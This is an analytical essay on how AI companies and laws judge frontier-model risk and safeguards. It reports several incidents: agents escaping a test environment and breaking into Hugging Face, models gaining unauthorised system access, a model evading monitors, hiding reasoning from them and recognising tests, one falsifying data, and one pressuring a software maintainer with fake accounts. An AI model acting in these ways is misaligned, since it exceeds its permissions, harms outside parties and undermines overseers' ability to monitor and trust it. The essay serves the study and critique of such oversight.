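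OpenAI treats any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it looks. A model that fails a hacking test in March might pass it in June with better tools and no further training.

Companies also have to decide where the burden of proof lies. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model meets the Critical threshold. A company that requires positive proof would treat the model as below the threshold, while one that requires the threshold to be ruled out, meaning a chance below 5%, would treat it as above. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes chosen the second approach out of "an abundance of caution". It did so in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI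 could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

Companies that must rule out danger are less likely to repeat the mistake in the Nimrod case, where a low rating ended the investigation. But OpenAI doesn't state how small the chance of danger has to be, and the governance framework describes the cautious approach as something the company has done, not as a requirement.

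As models improve, it also becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the threshold alone. It had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This approach is sensible because it lets a company examine the risk without first settling whether a model has crossed the threshold.

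### Deciding that the safeguards suffice

OpenAI may release a model with High capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first list the plausible ways the harm could happen. For each one, they then choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the minimum result it must achieve. They put the findings in a Safeguards Report, where they must also assess the residual risk and state the limits of the evidence.

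For each route to harm through misuse by people, OpenAI can make one or more of three claims, and it lists evidence that might support each.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get dangerous help from the model | How often red-teamers succeed with given resources, and how many jailbreaks turn up in use or through rewards | More attackers than expected could have such resources |
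| Monitoring stops misuse before it does too much harm | The share of misuse that monitors detect, staff response times, and the time needed to fix a new jailbreak | Every monitor could miss the same technique |
| The people with access won't misuse it | Signs of abuse as the company widens access in stages | An attacker could behave well until access is wide |

OpenAI has a separate list of claims it might make about harm that a model causes on its own initiative: the model can't carry out the harm alone, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems would catch it, or its surroundings confine it. To test the monitoring, red-teamers could train a deliberately hostile model and see whether the monitors notice it. To test confinement, they could run what OpenAI calls canary evaluations, in which a model tries to break a weaker copy of the security controls. A model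 that can't defeat the weaker copy probably can't defeat the real controls, unless it is hiding its ability.

This improves on the 2023 scorecard, under which OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards, an approach the company now calls flawed. Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes, or how quickly staff respond to it, is much closer to what an analyst needs for a risk model.

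OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks, but the published framework sets no minimum results. It says that one or more claims must "sufficiently" address every plausible known route to harm, without defining how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

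In the running example, suppose the company requires its filter to stop at least 85% of attempts and its account monitoring to stop at least 75%. In separate tests they stop 90% and 80%, so both pass. But because of the shared blind spot described earlier, the residual risk is 0.12 serious harms a year, above the tolerance of 0.1. The overall assessment of residual risk could reveal this, but only if somebody has tested the barriers together and the company has decided what residual risk it will accept. With no published tolerance, one reviewer could accept 0.12 and another reject 0.04, and both could say they had followed the framework.

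Google DeepMind's equivalent step is a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Staff write one once a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, and a governance body has to approve it before general release. A safety case may be more coherent than a list of separate tests, because its writers have to connect the evidence to the conclusion. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't publish a figure for acceptable risk.

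### Who approves the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, but it can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. That person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

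OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. A member who often recommended delay could therefore lose the seat, although nothing suggests this has happened. The board is the main check on leadership. It can reverse decisions, and its safety committee can review them and require reports. The advisory group may consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

The quality of the advice depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

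In reaching its verdict, the advisory group also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements after rigorously confirming the facts. It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

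This clause has some logic, because if every attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter on one model mostly inconveniences legitimate users. But if a rival's filter stops 50% of attempts and OpenAI's stops 90%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a 30% filter could later justify a further reduction. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this. To apply it, OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers would give up rather than switch to a rival if it kept the stricter filter, and experts are not good at predicting such behaviour. The public announcement is probably the more useful condition, since outsiders would at least learn that the standard has fallen.

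### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI had no safeguards standard for models that reached a Critical level. Until it specified one, its framework required it to "halt further development" of any such model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI released its Astra model before updating its safety framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening rather than just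 a reaction to the break-in. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient under the existing framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release on 3 September.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is still in force. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn its new practices into rules.

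OpenAI has partly filled the gap with separate announcements. It wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" attackers from using it for serious cyberattacks and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims set no measurable threshold, so nobody could use them to fail a safeguard that stopped 95% of attacks. The August announcement is more specific about monitoring inside the company. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could check the company's records to see whether staff followed that rule.

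### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to risk reports

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required the company to apply a fixed set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when a model reached certain capability thresholds. For misuse, Anthropic had planned four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. If Anthropic couldn't meet the required standard, it was supposed to restrict the model and, if necessary, pause training.

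The advantage of fixed levels is that a company chooses its safeguards before a particular launch is at stake. But Anthropic could still change the levels. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. It came eight days before the company first applied ASL-3 to a model, so critics could fairly ask whether Anthropic had changed the standard to fit its safeguards.

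Version 3.0, which Anthropic published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduces safety roadmaps and risk reports |
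| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold and that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's board. It also has power over the choice of reviewers, which is valuable because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones.

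Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by arguing that thresholds had become hard to apply, as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. It also argued that a company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe. Critics reply that the earlier policy was worth having because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. Anthropic pointed out in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

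Both sides have a point, because the new version assesses risk better but makes a weaker commitment. Reporting the total risk from all models shows how separately acceptable risks add up. Anthropic must also explain how much risk remains, whereas under version 2.2 it mainly had to check whether the required safeguards were in place. However, Anthropic has not published a numerical limit for the total risk, so although readers can see its estimate and reasoning, and outside reviewers can criticise them, neither can show that the company has broken its own rule.

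### What the laws require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires more of risk assessors than any company's framework does. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must model each systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models), estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable before they go ahead.

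The Code lets a company express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable format, using words, numbers or both. In the running example, a signatory could report "moderate", "unlikely, with high impact" or "0.04 serious harms a year, and probably between 0.005 and 0.5". Only the last would show a reader that the risk might well exceed a tolerance of 0.1.

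To decide what is acceptable, signatories normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They choose the tiers and the margin themselves. OpenAI says its system of three cybersecurity tiers "seeks to quantify" capabilities, but none of the tiers contains a number, and the top one repeats the Critical threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The company promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not give their size.

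Some of OpenAI's other commitments under the governance framework are more useful. It has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. For the filter, one such condition might be somebody publishing a reliable way around it. OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. These commitments suit a hazard that changes as attackers adapt, provided somebody checks whether the conditions have occurred.

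California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations and review the adequacy of those mitigations when deciding whether to release a model. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law leaves each company to decide what counts as adequate.

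A legal duty to follow their own frameworks gives companies a reason to write them vaguely. A developer that promises a filter that stops 90% of attacks breaks its framework, and possibly the law, if the filter stops only 88%. A breach is much harder to prove if the developer promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The law does make it riskier to ignore a framework altogether, and it lets outsiders compare what companies have written.

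New York came closer to setting its own standard. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court or regulator could have disagreed with the company's judgment. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

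### Whether the frameworks need numbers

In July 2025, SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the cyber risk models described earlier, rated the companies' risk management. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI considered even the best score weak. The ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework. They also reflect SaferAI's preference for explicit tolerances and quantitative estimates, so someone who doubts that such estimates are possible would give the scores less weight. The ratings measure how companies say they manage risk, so they can't show whether a safeguard works.

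Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, make the more basic criticism that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A plan to add safeguards at a threshold works only if the company notices the dangerous ability in time and can then tell whether its safeguards are good enough. In their view, better wording would not help, because nobody understands these systems well enough to justify going ahead.

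The events of 2026 give MIRI's criticism some support. OpenAI expected to have new rules before it had a Critical model, but it did not. However, it noticed the change before release and delayed part of its work, which is the purpose of a threshold. The criticism is strongest where the model might mislead its testers, because the company would then be relying on evidence the model could corrupt. It is weaker for ordinary misuse, where red-teamers can measure at least some of what they need to know.

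The main argument against numerical limits on risk is that current risk models are too immature to support them. Comparing an estimate as uncertain as the one for ransomware with a precise limit could make a guess look like a measurement. Anthropic had a similar problem with the first version of its policy, which included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer and couldn't predict it confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

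This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but a tolerance is a choice about how much harm to accept, and a company can make that choice without a mature risk model. In their paper on risk thresholds, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies set explicit limits on risk, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Outsiders could then ask why a company put a threshold where it did, even if nobody can calculate the residual risk precisely.

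Companies could also immediately publish the minimum result they require of each safeguard, such as how much effort a jailbreak must take or how quickly staff must respond to an alert. OpenAI's staff are already supposed to set these minimums. Red-teamers and auditors can measure the results without estimating how many criminals will attack next year. A company worried that exact figures would help attackers could show them to an outside reviewer and publish only whether the safeguards passed. Disclosing the minimums before testing, even if only to a reviewer, would stop a company from deciding what "sufficiently" means after seeing the results. Passing would not prove that the residual risk was tolerable, since that also depends on the number of attackers and on whether the safeguards fail together.

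## How AI companies have judged their safeguards in practice

The safety frameworks leave much of the judgment to whoever applies them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about four of their decisions to show what evidence they had, who weighed it, and how well the conclusions have held up.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The company's *System Card* (2025) says that it had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not clearly rule it out. Anthropic called the safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional".

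The evidence came from automated tests, uplift trials and sessions in which outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks involved in acquiring a virus, and several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic tested several versions saved during training, including some without safety training. It gave the decision-makers every version's scores, so an ability that showed up in only one version still counted.

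One team at Anthropic wrote the report on the model's capabilities and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed. This separated the assessors from the critics better than the Nimrod project did, although everyone involved in the final judgment worked for the company.

The system card contains less evidence about the safeguards than about the model, because Anthropic described the safeguards in a separate report. In one test, the company sent the model tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on many subjects. The share of harmless responses was 98.43% without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology requests, their main target. But the test used only single requests, so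 it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who kept trying new ways to disguise a request.

The best later evidence is that summer's laboratory trial, in which language models gave beginners no benefit on the main measure. The safeguards may therefore have been unnecessary, though the trial was small and tested only beginners. Even if they were unnecessary, that would not make adding them a bad decision, because a company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a severe danger should expect to add some it doesn't need.

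### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring at or near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show how close the model was to automating AI research. Anthropic nevertheless concluded, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in enough detail to compare it with good elicitation practice. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

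| Good practice | What Anthropic did | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability or a range | Offered a lowest answer that covered everything from 0% to 50% | A 1% chance and a 49% chance look the same |
| Use neutral wording | Labelled the key table as abilities "we don't expect to see" | The label may have lowered the answers |
| Include experts without a stake | Asked only its own employees | They share information and interests |
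| Treat high and low answers alike | Questioned only the five people whose answers implied more risk | The count of worrying answers could fall but not rise |
| Score experts on seed questions | METR mentions none | Nobody knows how well calibrated the staff were |

The most serious fault was the range of possible answers. If all 16 people had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a researcher, each would have chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic could then have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 30% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

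METR also wanted a sample larger than sixteen employees, though it considered this a minor issue. Expert panels are usually smaller than that. Anthropic could have learned much more from half a dozen people giving ranges and written reasons than from another fifty employees choosing from the same few answers.

The follow-up interviews are harder to judge, because analysts are supposed to clear up misunderstandings. Anthropic reported that the five people had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them moved to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

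METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure. But some of the other 11 may have had too high a threshold in mind, and a follow-up might have raised their answers. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by explaining the threshold again to all 16 people and collecting a second private answer from each, as in the IDEA protocol.

Anthropic could easily have found seed questions. For example, it could have asked what share of the next month's software bugs the model would fix without help, then scored the answers. METR had a particular reason to want such a check, because its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

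Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without showing that automation would become dangerous later in those fields than in AI research. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced researchers. For example, it could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

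METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had that record of public use when it made its decision in February. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

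The question became harder with newer models. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In such a close case, a survey that can't distinguish 1% from 49% would be of little use.

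### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model followed a serious failure in its own testing. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later.

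Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, trace the trouble to May, when agents began escaping controls inside OpenAI. They add that a METR investigation in August revealed a much worse incident than OpenAI had implied in its first announcements. All three are prominent critics of the AI companies, but the long delay before detection is undisputed.

On a bow-tie diagram, the central event would be a model getting out of its test environment. The barriers were isolation, meant to prevent this, and monitoring, meant to limit the damage. Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do, so isolation matters more in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could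 use tools.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it already used in its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had a working barrier but had not placed it on this path. A bow-tie drawn only for customer misuse would not have shown the gap.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also redesigned its networks so that a single break-in would not open the rest of the system. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed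 to run the models in that work.

Better isolation may not stay good enough for long, because a barrier that holds one model can fail against the next. OpenAI built a test from 22 pieces of software, modelled on the kinds it uses as a first layer of defence. Sol broke through one of them and Astra broke through ten. OpenAI has further layers of defence behind the first.

### Rating GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it had only a few days of tests and expert assessments. It spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence before confirming the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why ordinary benchmarks couldn't settle the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models write attacks for 41 known flaws in the Chrome software that runs web pages' code. But the model had probably seen some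 of these flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and exploited a different one from memory instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

The most direct evidence came from tests that OpenAI's own security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. They could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a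 well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement from Sol to Astra but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest. OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened systems, while its threshold refers to "many". The two sets of tests may have differed in how long the model could work or in what counted as "hardened". Another company might have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating, so OpenAI's judgment looks cautious.

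### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both attackers who misused Astra and harmful actions that Astra took without permission.

| Safeguard | Main evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse cyberattack requests | Resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, against 59% for Sol | The jailbreaks were designed to beat earlier models |
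| All misuse safeguards together | Four outside companies found no serious jailbreak | OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it then tried to block |
| Training to stay within permitted limits | 34 serious warnings in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for Sol | Astra showed more awareness of being tested |
| Monitoring for unauthorised actions | Can pause or end a conversation automatically | Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to |

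The tests against misuse had several strengths. Red-teamers attacked the model and its other safeguards together, so they could have found a disguise that beat several barriers at once. The outside companies were also told which layer had blocked them, which real attackers would not be. For biology, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they would be less likely to fail together. But the published results mostly show whether testers found a serious jailbreak, not how much effort a determined group would need to find one.

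OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to people it had vetted. In one set of tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the normal safeguards and 92% with vetted access. Vetted access helps defenders, who need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are dangerous. However, identity checks and account monitoring become the main barriers against someone who steals a vetted account or obtains one dishonestly.

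The argument about unauthorised actions is weaker. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially less useful to monitors, because the model could do more without writing anything down and had better control over what it wrote. The company was still willing to release Astra because it stayed within its restrictions more often than Sol in other tests. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, for instance, Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in more than half of the attempts and Astra never did.

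Those results are encouraging, but test awareness may explain part of them. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious warnings than Sol. This correction catches only awareness that a model writes down, so it becomes less reliable as models gain control over their written reasoning. That control could also weaken the monitoring, while making the behaviour test results look better than they should.

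Outside testers got mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where it appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days and saw frequent signs that Astra recognized it was being tested, so it did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way.

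OpenAI's leadership used an internal Safeguards Report and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to decide that the safeguards were sufficient. Readers can examine much of the evidence, but they can't tell how close the decision was because OpenAI's announcement did not estimate how much risk remained.

Astra has been available only since September, so even a clean record would show little about rare, severe attacks. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

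### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Those models included Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the report calls Model 2.

Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

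Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that it has not missed severe misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

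Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds that a model has unnoticed misalignment, and each reason cuts those odds to a third. Four independent reasons would leave about a 1% chance. But if all four depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would show detectable signs, they might be worth little more than one reason, which alone would leave a 25% chance. The same problem arises when an assessor counts several barriers as independent although they can fail together.

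Anthropic asked METR to review the part of its Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

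### Why agreement does not validate the reasoning

Two assessors can agree on today's risk but expect very different levels of risk from the next model. Suppose both estimate risk by multiplying the chance that a model is misaligned, the chance that it could cause a catastrophe, and the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Trusts the training and safeguards | Trusts the limits on capability |
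|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment | 2% | 40% |
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk once a model is certainly capable enough | 0.2% | 20% |

Both assessors would approve today's model. If the next model were clearly capable of causing a catastrophe, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 100. A company that took the second assessor's agreement as evidence that its training and safeguards work would release the new model with far too much confidence.

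The reason for a safety verdict also determines how long the verdict stays valid. Capabilities can rise sharply within months, so a verdict that relies on a model's limited capabilities needs rechecking for every stronger model. A model that hid its abilities would still appear safe in that check.

Later discoveries gave more reason to doubt the monitoring. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Staff discovered it in August while collecting records to share with METR.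 They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet after telling them they were in a simulation. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models had harmful aims. They are stronger evidence that detection was poor, since the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. It happened before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but nobody could consider it when judging that model because it had not yet been detected.

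The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Mythos 5 also misbehaved, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. This evidence makes METR's doubts about Anthropic's reasoning look well founded, though it does not rule out a low risk of catastrophe.

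### What outside reviewers can see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since at least October 2025, when *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claims about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The terms of the reviews have changed from one to the next, which affects how much readers can rely on each one.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication |
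|---|---|---|
| Review of the automated research claims for Opus 4.6 (May) | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could remove passages or block the review, but did neither |
| Review of the misalignment claims for the July models (October) | The internal version of the risk report | Could remove passages or block the review, but did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November) | Extensive non-public data | Removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

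A company's power to block publication can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and both reviews were quite critical. METR has said it wants to end such vetoes. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that it could not block publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news site (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026).

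Reviewers given more access have not always been able to publish more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk but could not include most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable because details of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its reading of the hidden evidence, much of which METR acknowledged could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

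Reviewers also depend on the company to give them the relevant information. METR could not have asked about the January incident during its spring reviews of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. Outside scrutiny later helped to uncover the incident, and it has also improved the reports. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 during a review that METR (2026) published in March.

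Reviews of this kind are still voluntary. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a wider pilot, and the participating companies had no right to approve the report before publication. METR still warned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

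Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

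An auditor could check many facts that outsiders now take on trust, such as whether monitoring was running during every hacking test and what all 16 people wrote in a survey before anyone contacted them. Judging whether the safeguards are adequate is harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure for deciding that a risk was low, but would need a stated tolerance and a reliable way to measure the risk against it to confirm that the risk was low enough.
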